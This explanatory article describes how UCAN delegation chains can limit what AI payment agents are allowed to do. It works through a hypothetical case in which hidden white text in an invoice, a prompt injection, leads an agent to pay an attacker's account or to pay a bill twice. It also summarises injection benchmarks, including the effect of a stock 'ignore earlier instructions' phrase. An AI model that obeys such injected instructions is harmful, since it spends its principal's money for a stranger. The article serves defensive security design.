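# Limiting AI agents with UCAN delegation chains and detecting actions outside the delegated scope

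## Background: how programs receive authority and why AI agents strain the usual methods

User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) is a format for signed tokens that let one party pass some of its authority to another. The recipient can pass on the same authority or a smaller part of it, and each handover adds a signed link to a chain that leads back to the owner. The party at the end of the chain can be an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. UCAN is a form of authorization, the part of computer security that deals with what a person or program may do. Establishing who they are is a separate task, called authentication.

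Suppose a furniture company wants an agent to read the invoices that arrive by email and pay its suppliers what it owes them. Because it is quickest, the finance manager gives the agent the login that the finance department already uses with its payment service. With that login the agent can pay anybody, up to the department's daily limit, although the job only requires payments to about forty suppliers. One morning an invoice for €1,840 arrives, apparently from the company that supplies varnish. Below the total, white text on the white page states that the supplier has changed banks and that an overdue balance of €4,800 must be paid to the new account first. A clerk would not see this text, but the agent reads it, treats it as part of the job and makes the payment. The payment service moves the money because the login is valid. Whoever wrote the hidden text caused the payment without stealing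 a password or having any rights at the payment service.

### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

Most computer systems use access control lists to decide who may do what. Each resource has a list of users and what each may do, and the system checks it when a request comes in. A capability is a transferable, unforgeable grant of authority to do a specific thing to a specific resource, held by the program that wants to act. Gozalishvili, Holmgren and colleagues (2021), in *User Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) Specification*, compare an access list to a bouncer who checks identity cards against a guest list, and a UCAN capability to a cinema ticket, which the holder can give to a friend without asking the cinema. The comparison is loose, as they admit. A UCAN names its recipient, so stealing one is not enough to use it.

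*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although people often treat them as the columns and rows of one table. With an access list, a program names the resource it wants, and the system separately checks whether the program's user has the right to use it. A capability both identifies the resource and carries the right to use it. Access lists also need a fairly stable set of names, so they suit employees, who come and go slowly, better than programs, which start and stop all the time. A program therefore usually runs under the account of whoever started it and gets all of that account's authority. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The invoice agent, for example, doesn't select a right to pay the new account. It requests the payment,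 and the system allows it because the agent is using the department's login.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of how a program can misuse its authority. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory. Engineers therefore gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler wrote debugging output, and one user supplied the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

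Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write users' output in its home directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but there were other sensitive files, and more would be added. The engineers did add a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but they soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of a name, so a user who has no capability to the billing file cannot designate it as the output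 file.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its login corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the account number in white letters corresponds to the file name that a stranger supplied. Capabilities would help but would not guarantee safety. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that holds several capabilities and tries each until one works is still at risk of the confused deputy problem.

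### Permission and authority

The usual advice is to give every program the least authority that its job requires. That minimum depends on how the program receives its request. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates this with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes two names to the copying program, which must then be able to open any file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens the two files first and passes only those to the program, which could do its work with no other access. An AI agent that reads payees' names from invoices and holds a login that can pay any of them works like "cp".

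A list of what a program may do directly leaves out the effects it can cause through others. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) separates permission, which covers the actions a program may itself perform on things it can reach, from authority, which covers all the effects it can cause, direct or indirect. In Miller's example, Alice may write to the system's password file and Bob may not, but Bob can send Alice messages and Alice writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has authority over the file without permission to write to it. Similarly, the varnish supplier has permission to send email, and it has authority over the company's money for as long as the agent follows instructions in invoices.

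Permissions are easy to look up, but authority depends on how programs behave. Miller concludes that in general nobody can calculate authority exactly, only put an upper bound on it, and that the bound gets tighter as more is known about the programs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms and of their bounds. Since a language model's behaviour is hard to predict, it is prudent to set an agent's bound by assuming that it may make any request its permissions allow. Gozalishvili and colleagues quote Miller's distinction with approval but use "authority" for the set of capabilities in a token, which is closer to what Miller calls permission. A token can limit what the invoice agent asks of the payment service, but it does not restrict a human colleague whom the agent persuades by email to make the payment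 instead.

### Prompt injection

An agent acts through tool calls. The software around the model gives it descriptions of the available functions, the model produces a structured request (create a payment, this payee, this amount), and the software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for linking models to outside tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The paper argues that the right time to decide on authorization is when the tool is called. By then, the person who asked for the work, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service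 that receives the request may all be different parties, and a valid credential does not establish whose authority is being used.

The white sentence in the invoice is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix completely. In SQL injection, an older attack, data typed into a form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can stop it because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers to put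 deterministic limits, outside the model, on what the system can do.

The same post relays a simple rule that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. This seems right for an assistant that summarises mail from strangers. The invoice agent, however, has to pay suppliers based on what they write, and the company wants it to follow some of the instructions in their invoices. Under this rule it could not pay them, because suppliers have no right to make payments from the company's account.

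Researchers measure the danger by staging attacks and reporting the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 steal data. Each test starts after the agent has fetched the poisoned text, and a direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent's next step is the harmful call. Attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% of the time when they included a stock phrase ordering the agent to ignore all earlier instructions. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these rates don't describe current agents.

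*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the test closer to real work. The agent has to plan, choose among tools and finish the user's task in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency or bank whose contents change as it acts. Fixed code then inspects the state of the environment to check whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. A second model was not used as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, including a request to pay a bill from a text file and an attacker's order to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, which is close to the furniture company's case.

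AgentDojo is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs of 13 models from six providers on it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer suite, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. AgentDyn is a better match for invoices, because an agent that ignored everything a supplier wrote would be safe but unable to do its job.

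### Delegation that a third party can check

If the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following, the limits on its authority have to be set outside it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that an agent should carry these limits in a form that outsiders can verify. Under what they call authenticated delegation, a third party can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permissions the action needs.

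South and colleagues base their case on the weakness of the alternatives. A user can put limits in the prompt, for example by giving an agent credit card details and telling it to keep to a budget when it books a flight, but the limit holds only if the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it into doing otherwise. A company that deploys agents can block certain actions or websites on its own side, but the service an agent uses receives no information about the restriction. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and returns a video assessment that the agent cannot process, so the doctor gets a recommendation based on only part of the record. If the credential had described the agent, the portal could have asked for human review.

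The argument supports verifiable delegation in general and is not specific to UCAN. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. They argue from design and hypothetical cases and do not measure how much harm such credentials would prevent.

UCAN meets the demand for outside verification with three ordinary cryptographic tools: public-key signatures, decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and content identifiers. A signer uses a secret private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A DID is a name that needs no central registrar. Some types of DID require a lookup in an outside registry, but did:key, the type every UCAN implementation must support, is a public key written as text, so anyone who has the name can check the signature.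 Brooklyn Zelenka, UCAN's editor, explained in a conference talk that DIDs establish who you are and UCANs show what you can do. A content identifier is a hash of the token, a short string computed from its contents. Any change to the token produces a different hash, so a request can cite the delegations behind it by their hashes, and nobody can substitute an altered delegation under the same hash.

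Little of this is new. SPKI/SDSI, a certificate scheme from the 1990s, already granted authority directly to keys and let the holders delegate it, as Kuri (2025) recounts in *Vouchsafe*. Macaroons, which Google researchers presented in 2014, are tokens to which a holder can add further restrictions. They use keyed hashes instead of public-key signatures, so they are small and fast, but only services that hold the secret keys can check them. Biscuit tokens combine public-key signatures with a small logic language for stating conditions, and a verifier can check them offline. UCAN began at Fission, a startup whose software kept data under users' control on a peer-to-peer file network that had no good authorization system. In a reply that Karp relayed in *UCAN web site is live* (2025), Zelenka recalled that once the team knew what to search for, they found that their prototypes looked much like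 SPKI/SDSI. Fission's *User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) Resources* also credits macaroons with shaping much of the early design. Biscuit is more a similar system than a source for UCAN, and Gozalishvili and colleagues list it as related work that differs mainly in its format.

### Out of scope and off purpose

Suppose the furniture company now gives the agent a UCAN instead of the department's login. The token permits payments of up to €5,000 each to accounts on a list of approved suppliers. The white sentence again misleads the agent, which asks to send €4,800 to the new account. That account is not on the list, so the payment service refuses. The request is an out-of-scope action, meaning one that the delegation chain does not authorise. The payment service can detect this from the request and the chain, without any information about the varnish or the agent's reason for asking.

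Suppose the hidden sentence instead says that last month's payment never arrived and that the agent should send the €1,840 again to the supplier's usual account. The payee is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so the payment service correctly accepts the request, and the company pays twice. This is an off-purpose action, meaning one that the chain authorises but that does not serve the purpose for which the company gave the authority. It can also happen without an attacker, if the agent misreads a reminder as a new invoice. AgentDojo's travel tasks include a similar case, in which the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. A token that permits hotel bookings with no limit on price or city would allow this.

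Miller and colleagues described the same problem in the Tymshare story, where the compiler was authorized to write to the billing file but used that authority "for the wrong purpose". Capabilities solved that case by putting the off-purpose action out of scope. Once users had to hand over a capability for the file they wanted written, a request to overwrite the bills failed the ordinary authorization check. The company could try the same with its agent by issuing a token for one invoice, one payee and one exact amount, but somebody would then have to read the invoice before the agent did to set those limits.

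## The case for signed delegation chains: how UCAN limits an agent

The furniture company cannot write a token for each invoice without reading the invoices first, but it can set standing limits on which suppliers can be paid, how much each payment can be, and when the authority expires. Advocates of delegation chains think these limits belong inside the grant of authority, signed by whoever gives it. A service that receives a request can then check the limits without contacting a central server, and an agent that passes on its authority can tighten the limits but never loosen them.

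Gozalishvili and colleagues base this case on the drawbacks of access control lists. Every service that relies on a list has to be able to reach it, and if the operator copies the list to several servers, the copies can become inconsistent. Somebody also has to write rules for every situation in advance, which gets harder as the system grows. UCAN has no authorization server between the requester and the resource. Each request includes the signed chain as evidence, so two organisations can work together without first agreeing on a shared list of users.

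UCAN's designers had shared documents and peer-to-peer storage in mind, but the argument applies fairly directly to AI agents. A coordinating agent may start a helper that exists for only a few minutes, and nobody is likely to add it to an access list. With UCAN, the helper generates a key pair and the coordinator signs a delegation to it. Gozalishvili and colleagues recommend a separate key for each device and each use, so that a thief who steals one key gets only that key's authority. The chain also records who gave authority to whom.

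The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) argues more broadly that access control now has to make controlled sharing easy, which requires delegation. It traces today's access control to early multi-user computers, whose designers wanted to keep users strictly apart and gave little thought to sharing. People got by with the resulting systems, often by compromising security to get their work done, but DIF argues that agents built on language models have made this untenable.

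Without a central server, a service must still keep a record of which requests it has already carried out, and it needs a way to learn when a delegator has revoked a delegation.

### The fields of a delegation

Suppose the company tries UCAN on its smallest bills. Its suppliers of screws and sandpaper send a lot of invoices, nearly all for less than €500, and the company lets a coordinating agent pay them. The delegation looks like this, with short invented names in place of the long keys and account numbers:

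```json
{
  "iss": "did:key:zCompany",
  "aud": "did:key:zCoordinator",
  "sub": "did:key:zCompany",
  "cmd": "/payment/create",
  "pol": [
    ["==", ".currency", "EUR"],
    [">", ".amount", 0],
    ["<=", ".amount", 500],
    ["or", [
      ["==", ".payee", "screws-account"],
      ["==", ".payee", "sandpaper-account"]
    ]]
  ],
  "nonce": {"/": {"bytes": "q83vEjRWeJCrze8S"}},
  "meta": {"note": "Invoices for January"},
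  "nbf": 1798761600,
  "exp": 1801440000
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) signs the delegation, and the audience (`aud`) receives it. Both are identified by DIDs. The signature must match the issuer's key, so the coordinator cannot write itself a delegation from the company.

The subject, `sub`, is the party whose authority the chain passes on. In the first delegation, the issuer and the subject are the same, because a chain has to start with whoever has the authority. According to UCAN's delegation specification, the subject is also the resource unless the delegation indicates otherwise. In this example, the company's DID therefore identifies its account at the payment service, and the company's signature is enough to show that the account's owner agreed. If the account were in an outside system, the payment service would have to check separately that the company owned it.

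The command, `cmd`, is the kind of action, and the policy, `pol`, lists conditions on the action's details. A subject, command and policy together make up a capability.

The `nonce` is a value, usually random, that makes each token unique. Two delegations with the same terms then have different hashes, so the company can revoke one and keep the other. Gozalishvili and colleagues consider twelve random bytes sufficient in many cases. The optional `meta` field can hold other signed information, such as the note about January.

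The last two fields set when the delegation is valid, in seconds since the start of 1970. The delegation is not valid before `nbf` and expires at `exp`, so this one covers January 2027. An issuer may leave out `nbf`, which makes the token valid immediately. The `exp` field is required, but an issuer can set it to null for a token that never expires. Gozalishvili and colleagues advise issuers to keep the period as short as they can and to allow for clocks that differ by up to a minute.

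The JSON above is the readable form. To sign it, the company's software converts it to DAG-CBOR, a binary format with only one encoding for any content. Otherwise, two programs could encode the same delegation differently and compute different hashes for it, and the signature check could fail. The software then wraps the result in an envelope with the signature, a header that identifies the signature method, and a tag that marks the token as a delegation and gives the format version.

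A delegation permits payments but does not order one. To make a payment, the agent signs a separate invocation containing the command and its arguments, such as the payee and the amount. According to UCAN's invocation specification, some teams have used a bare UCAN as the request when the context made the intention clear. The specification separates invocations from delegations because an invocation contains strictly more information, adding the instruction to use the authority that the delegation grants.

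### Commands

A command is a path, written in lowercase with a slash before each segment. A shorter path covers every longer path that begins with the same whole segments. In an example from Gozalishvili and colleagues, `/crypto` covers `/crypto/sign` but not `/stack/pop` or `/cryptocurrency`. A verifier that only checked whether one string begins with the other would wrongly accept `/cryptocurrency`.

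If the company delegated `/payment` instead of `/payment/create`, the coordinator could use every payment command, perhaps including `/payment/refund` and `/payment/cancel`. A delegation also covers commands added later under the same path, and the specification allows a service to add new features as subpaths of existing commands. If the payment service later introduced `/payment/create/recurring`, the coordinator's existing delegation would cover it. The company's policy would still apply, but a policy written for single payments would not limit how often a recurring payment repeats.

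The resource also determines what a command does. Gozalishvili and colleagues mention that `/crud/update` could overwrite a row in one database and only add an entry to a log in another. The company therefore cannot tell from a command's name alone what the agent may do, and has to read the payment service's documentation. The guarantee that authority never grows along a chain applies to the tokens, and it assumes that the service does not change what its commands do.

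### Policies

A policy is a list of statements about an invocation's arguments, and every statement must be true. Most statements have three parts: an operator, a selector that picks out an argument, and a value to compare it with. The statement `["<=", ".amount", 500]` uses the selector `.amount` and requires the amount to be at most 500, so an invocation with an amount of 350 passes and one with 501 fails.

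The comparison operators are `==`, `!=`, `<`, `<=`, `>` and `>=`. Equality is exact and applies to whole structures, so a list with one extra item is not equal to the original. The inequalities treat 500 and 500.00 as the same number. The `like` operator compares text with a pattern, often called a glob, in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters, including none. The pattern has no other special characters, and even an extra space counts as a difference. The policy `["like", ".payee", "DE*"]` accepts every account number that starts with DE, which for bank accounts means any account in Germany.

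Statements combine with `and`, `or` and `not`. For arguments that contain a list, `all` requires every item to pass a statement, while `any` requires only one. UCAN's delegation specification gives an example policy with the condition `["any", ".to", ["like", ".", "*@example.com"]]`, which accepts a message to both bob@example.com and carol@elsewhere.example.com because Bob's address matches. To keep an agent's messages inside its own domain, a company would have to use `all`.

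UCAN's selectors come from jq, a tool for searching JSON data. A selector can pick a named field (`.amount`), an item by its position in a list (`.to[0]` for the first, `.to[-1]` for the last), a range of items, or the entire set of arguments (`.`). A question mark after a field makes it optional, so a missing value becomes null instead of causing a failure. UCAN leaves out the rest of jq, including arithmetic and regular expressions, which match patterns in text.

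This makes policies simple to evaluate but limits what they can express. The verifier puts the arguments into the statements and checks whether each is true, without running code that the delegator wrote or looking anything up. But a statement can compare an argument only with a constant, not with another argument, so the company cannot require that the payment be no larger than the invoice total, even if the invocation contains both numbers. A statement also cannot add up the lines of an invoice.

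An error in checking a policy normally causes the request to be refused. If the agent sends the amount as text instead of a number, `["<=", ".amount", 500]` is false and the payment service refuses. Inside `not`, the same error can let a request through. The statement `["not", [">", ".amount", 500]]` sets the same limit for numbers, but an amount of "900" written as text passes because the inner comparison is false and `not` turns it into true. An `or` with no alternatives is also true in UCAN, although it is false in ordinary logic. If the company's software built the list of payees from a database query that returned nothing, the coordinator could pay anyone.

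### Why authority cannot grow along a chain

The coordinating agent has other work to do and leaves the smallest bills to a sub-agent. It signs a second delegation:

```json
{
  "iss": "did:key:zCoordinator",
  "aud": "did:key:zPayer",
  "sub": "did:key:zCompany",
  "cmd": "/payment/create",
  "pol": [["<=", ".amount", 200]],
  "nonce": {"/": {"bytes": "AQIDBAUGBwgJCgsM"}},
  "exp": 1800230400
}
```

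The issuer is now the coordinator, which was the audience of the first delegation. The delegations form a chain because the audience of each must be the issuer of the next. The subject is still the company, since the money belongs to the company.

The coordinator's policy has only one condition and doesn't mention the suppliers. It doesn't have to, because the arguments of an invocation must satisfy every policy in the chain. Here is what happens to four payments in euros that the sub-agent might request:

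| Payment | Company's policy | Coordinator's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €150 to the screw supplier | Passes | Passes | Allowed |
| €350 to the screw supplier | Passes | Fails | Refused |
| €150 to an unknown account | Fails | Passes | Refused |
| €4,800 to an unknown account | Fails | Fails | Refused |

In mathematical terms, let S₁ be the set of arguments that satisfy the first policy in a chain, S₂ the set that satisfies the second, and so on up to Sₙ. The last delegate can use only the arguments in all of these sets:

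S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

An intersection is never larger than any of the sets that go into it, so each new link leaves S the same or makes it smaller. Suppose hidden text in an invoice leads the coordinator to sign a delegation that allows payments of up to €50,000 to anyone. The set for the second link is now much larger, but its intersection with the company's policy still contains only payments of up to €500 to the two suppliers.

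The coordinator can, however, restore the authority it withheld. If it signs a new delegation without adding a limit of its own, the sub-agent can pay up to €500 instead of €200. The €200 limit therefore protects the company if the sub-agent misbehaves, but only the company's own limits protect it if the coordinator does.

The verifier checks a request's arguments against each policy separately, so it also never has to work out whether one policy is stricter than another, which could be difficult when both contain patterns and nested conditions. The drawback is that the coordinator may sign a useless delegation without anyone noticing at the time. If the coordinator allowed payments only to the varnish supplier, who is not on the company's list, no payment would satisfy both policies and every request would fail.

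Commands follow a stricter rule than policies. A delegator can pass on only the command it has or a longer path beneath it, so authority over `/payment/create` does not let the coordinator delegate `/payment`. Time limits combine much as policies do, so a chain is valid from the latest start time to the earliest expiry. For the sub-agent, that is from 1 January, when the company's delegation begins, to the start of 18 January, when the coordinator's ends.

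The guarantee applies to a single chain. Gozalishvili and colleagues make clear that combining capabilities can only add to the total, so an agent that holds several chains can do anything that any of them allows. If another department separately let the sub-agent pay a caterer up to €1,000, the coordinator's €200 limit would not restrict that payment. To know what an agent can do, an auditor has to find every delegation it holds. The €500 limit also applies to each payment and does not cap the number of payments.

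### Three grants that are almost unlimited

UCAN allows some very broad delegations, and its delegation specification warns about them. The broadest command is `/`, which Gozalishvili and colleagues call "Top" and compare to a superuser's permission. It covers every command the subject accepts, including ones unrelated to payments. According to the specification, a delegate with this command can revoke delegations and use any resources that others have delegated to the subject. With some types of DID, it can also replace the subject's private keys. An agent with this authority over the company's DID could lock the company out of its own account.

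An empty policy, written `[]`, sets no conditions on the arguments. How serious that is depends on where the policy appears in the chain. In the company's delegation, it would let the coordinator pay any amount to any account. In the coordinator's delegation to the sub-agent, it would only give the sub-agent the same authority as the coordinator, because the company's policy would still apply. A reviewer who sees only the last token cannot tell which case applies.

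The third kind of broad grant has a null subject, and UCAN calls it a Powerline. It automatically passes on any authority the issuer receives, from any subject, including authority received later. UCAN's specification gives the example of Alice, who has a main key and wants to use her phone, tablet and laptop interchangeably. Her main key signs a Powerline with the command `/` to each device. If an email server later delegates `/msg/send` to her main key, her tablet can send email without another signature. When the server checks the tablet's request, it replaces the null with the subject of the previous delegation in the chain. A chain cannot begin with a Powerline, because a Powerline must pass on some subject's authority.

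This is a sensible way to link one person's devices, which ought to have the same rights, but it is much riskier for an AI agent. A finance manager might sign a Powerline to an assistant agent in January to avoid approving each new task. If the company gave the manager authority over the payroll in March, the agent would get that authority too, and the manager might have forgotten about the Powerline by then. A narrower command, a policy or an expiry date would limit the damage. The specification allows all of these and includes an example that passes on only the right to read data.

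### What the format leaves out

A policy can check only what is in the invocation. The company might want the agent to pay an invoice only if the screws have arrived, or only while the month's spending is below €3,000. These conditions depend on facts outside the invocation, and UCAN's delegation specification leaves them to the executor, the service that carries out the action. The specification recommends that the command include the relevant fact as an argument. Its example is a day-of-the-week field, which a policy could require to be Friday. This makes the condition visible in the token, but the agent fills in the argument, so it could claim on a Tuesday that it was Friday unless the payment service checks the date. A claim that the screws had arrived would be harder to verify, since the payment service has no access to the company's warehouse.

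The `meta` field doesn't limit anything either. Gozalishvili and colleagues specify that its contents must have no meaning for the delegation chain. The signed note "Invoices for January" in the company's delegation therefore wouldn't stop a payment for a February invoice that met the policy. A company can use this field to record the purpose of a delegation, but a standard verifier will ignore it.

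UCAN also cannot stop a delegate from sharing its authority. The sub-agent can delegate to a third agent without telling the coordinator or the company, so nobody can be sure of having a complete list of the agents able to spend the company's money. Gozalishvili and colleagues acknowledge that UCAN does not provide this kind of confinement, which would require every process to be online. The older SPKI scheme has a setting that lets an issuer forbid further delegation, and the UCAN format has no equivalent. Such a ban would have limited effect, because the sub-agent could still make payments on the third agent's behalf, as Alice did for Bob in Miller's password file example.

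UCAN also has no special protection against an attacker who intercepts the setup. If the coordinator asks a new sub-agent for its DID and an attacker substitutes their own, the coordinator signs a valid delegation to the attacker. Somebody might notice the attacker's DID in the chain, but the verifier would not reject it because the delegation is valid. Gozalishvili and colleagues advise delegators to confirm the recipient's identity and use a secure channel.

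The most practical gap is that a typical payment service doesn't accept UCANs. The company could put a small program in front of it that checks each chain and then makes the payment with the finance department's ordinary login. Gozalishvili and colleagues consider this arrangement compatible with UCAN but warn that it gives weaker guarantees, since there is more to attack and part of the authorization happens elsewhere. The program would have the same broad authority that the agent had at the start, but it would still be a considerable improvement because it would be ordinary code that doesn't follow instructions in invoices.

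### Status and use

The current UCAN specification, version 1.0.0-rc.1, is a release candidate rather than a final version, and no later release seems to have appeared by December 2026. The specification documents are still inconsistent in places. One example in the main specification uses an operator called `match`, while the delegation specification defines only `like`.

Version 1.0 is also a substantial redesign. According to UCAN's guide for library developers, earlier versions used JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login tokens on the web, while the new one has its own envelope and binary encoding. The policy language and the structure of subject, command and policy are also new. Experience with an older version is therefore only partial evidence about the current one.

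The best-documented production use of UCAN, at the file-storage company Storacha, involved no AI. A customer's files belonged to a "Space", which had its own key pair and DID and delegated authority to the customer's software. Storacha called this software an agent, but it was an ordinary client program. In one example from the documentation, a developer's server gives each user of an app a delegation that expires after 24 hours and includes only the four abilities needed for uploading. The user can then send files directly to Storacha, so the developer doesn't have to route them through a server to keep an API key secret. The user cannot delete anything with this delegation because it doesn't include the ability to remove files.

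This is good evidence that a commercial service can run on short-lived, narrow delegations. It is much weaker evidence about policies, because Storacha described a capability as an ability and a resource, without the conditions on arguments that the furniture company needs for its €500 limit. To save customers from having to look after a Space's private key, the Space delegated its capabilities to the customer's email address, and Storacha stored the delegation. A customer with a new device could then recover access through an email check, much like a password reset. The chain was still verifiable, but in practice customers relied on a central company and their email provider to regain access.

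Storacha later launched a second storage service, Forge, which Filecoin News also linked to UCAN. Work on software for version 1.0 continued with fil-forge's *ucantone* (2026), a Go library that supports delegations with policies. Its introductory examples show how closely a policy has to match the arguments. One delegation requires that `all` the addresses in the `to` field end in "@example.com", but the sample invocation that follows gives a single address instead of a list. Under the specification, `all` is false for anything other than a collection, so that policy would reject the message even though the address is permitted.

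Interest in UCAN for AI agents is recent. *Delegation technologies* (Karp, 2026) included it among the candidates for a DIF task force on delegating authority to agents. Karp is not neutral, since UCAN's authors thank him for his advice on capabilities. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a draft that a DIF working group agreed on in November, assesses authorization schemes for agents by how explicit, loggable and enforceable they make delegation. A developer's forum post, *Building DRS*, proposes using UCAN 1.0 for "delegation receipts" that would prove who authorised an agent's action and with what limits. The developer had not yet written any code and was looking for people with experience of capability systems to criticise the design.

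## How a verifier recognises an action outside the delegated scope

The sub-agent that pays the furniture company's smallest bills now holds a chain of two delegations that together let it pay two suppliers up to €200 at a time until 18 January 2027. The payment service needs no information about these delegations until the sub-agent requests a payment. It then acts as the verifier and checks the request against the chain before it moves any money. An agent can also check a chain when it first receives a delegation, but the chain may expire before the agent uses it, so UCAN's delegation specification requires the check before execution.

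### From holding authority to using it

UCAN's invocation specification uses a borrowed car to explain the difference between a delegation and a request. Akiko is going away for the weekend and hands Boris her car keys at a café. Boris can now drive the car whenever he wants, but Akiko might find it rude if he drove off at once. If she had asked him to run errands by car, she would expect him to leave. Handing over the keys delegates authority to Boris, and asking him to run the errands is a request to use it. Programmers make the same distinction between naming a function and calling it, which runs it.

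Separating delegations from invocations also protects against theft. A delegation carries only its issuer's signature, so if the payment service treated it as a request, anyone with a copy could trigger a payment. An invocation needs a fresh signature from the audience of the last delegation, which a thief cannot produce without that audience's private key.

On Monday 11 January, the sub-agent reads an invoice for €150 from the screw supplier and signs this invocation, again with short names in place of the real identifiers:

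```json
{
  "iss": "did:key:zPayer",
  "sub": "did:key:zCompany",
  "aud": "did:key:zPaymentService",
  "cmd": "/payment/create",
  "args": {
    "payee": "screws-account",
    "amount": 150,
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "prf": [
    {"/": "hash-of-company-delegation"},
    {"/": "hash-of-coordinator-delegation"}
  ],
  "nonce": {"/": {"bytes": "Zk3vQ0x9TgG1sYbR"}},
  "exp": 1799661900
}
```

The issuer is now the party making the request, and the subject is still the company. The audience is the executor, and the sub-agent could leave this field out if the subject carried out its own payments. `args` holds the values the verifier checks against the policies, and `prf`, short for proofs, lists the delegations by their hashes. This invocation expires at 10:05, five minutes after the sub-agent signs it. The specification recommends a limit of a few minutes, so that an attacker who intercepts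 an invocation has little time to use it. An invoker can also add the time of signing, but a verifier shouldn't rely on it because the invoker could enter a false time.

### The verification procedure

The checks come from several UCAN specifications, and the payment service can carry them out in this order:

1. Signatures. Find every delegation that the invocation cites, and check that each delegation and the invocation itself carry a valid signature from their issuer.
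2. Chain. Check that the subject issued the first delegation, that the audience of each delegation issued the next one, and that the audience of the last delegation issued the invocation.
3. Subject. Check that the subject is the same throughout. If a delegation after the first has a null subject, use the subject of the delegation before it.
4. Command. Check that each delegation's command covers the command of the next delegation, and that the last one covers the invocation's command.
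5. Policy. Check that the invocation's arguments satisfy every policy in the chain.
6. Time. Check that the current time is between the latest start and the earliest expiry in the chain, and that the invocation has not expired.
7. Revocation. Check that nobody with the right to do so has revoked any of the delegations.
8. Replay. Check that the service has not accepted this same invocation before, and record its hash.

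The payment service refuses the request if any check fails. It also refuses if it cannot find one of the cited delegations, because Gozalishvili and colleagues require validation to fail when a token is missing. The service can cache the result of checking a delegation's signature, which saves work when the sub-agent pays many bills under one chain. It still has to check each new set of arguments, the time and any revocations.

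These checks assume that the subject owns the resource. If the account is in an outside system, the payment service must also confirm ownership when it makes the payment, as Gozalishvili and colleagues require.

Independently written verifiers may disagree because the invocation specification is inconsistent on two points. It puts the subject's delegation first in `prf` in one passage and last in another. *invocation* (2025), a package for the Go programming language, documents putting it last, so the package would apparently refuse the example above even though the sub-agent has the authority it needs. The specification also makes the executor the invocation's audience when the executor is not the subject, but elsewhere requires the audience to match the subject. The company and its payment service would need to agree on both points before exchanging tokens.

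The Go package has a separate error for most kinds of failure, including a broken chain, a wrong subject, an uncovered command and an unsatisfied policy, but it lists none for revocation or replay. The library that contains the package, *go-ucan* (2026), supports only the main, delegation and invocation specifications as of its September 2026 release. A payment service that uses the library would therefore have to add its own check for revoked delegations, and probably one for replays too.

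### Replays

An attacker who intercepts the €150 invocation cannot change the payee without invalidating the signature, but could send the whole message again. The second copy would pass steps 1 to 7 if it arrived before 10:05. To stop this, the payment service keeps the hashes of invocations it has accepted and refuses any it has seen before. The random nonce ensures that two separate payments of €150 to the same supplier have different hashes. Gozalishvili and colleagues also allow a service to require that each party's nonces always increase, so that it could remember only the latest nonce from each party.

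Karp (2026) pointed out in *How long do you have to remember a nonce?*, a post to a mailing list on capability systems, that a service relying on nonces alone would have to keep them forever. If invocations have an expiry date, the service can delete its record of each one after that date, because the time check will reject the invocation anyway. If the payment service accepts invocations for an extra minute to allow for inaccurate clocks, it should keep their hashes for that minute too. UCAN also permits invocations that never expire, and a service that accepted those could never safely delete their hashes.

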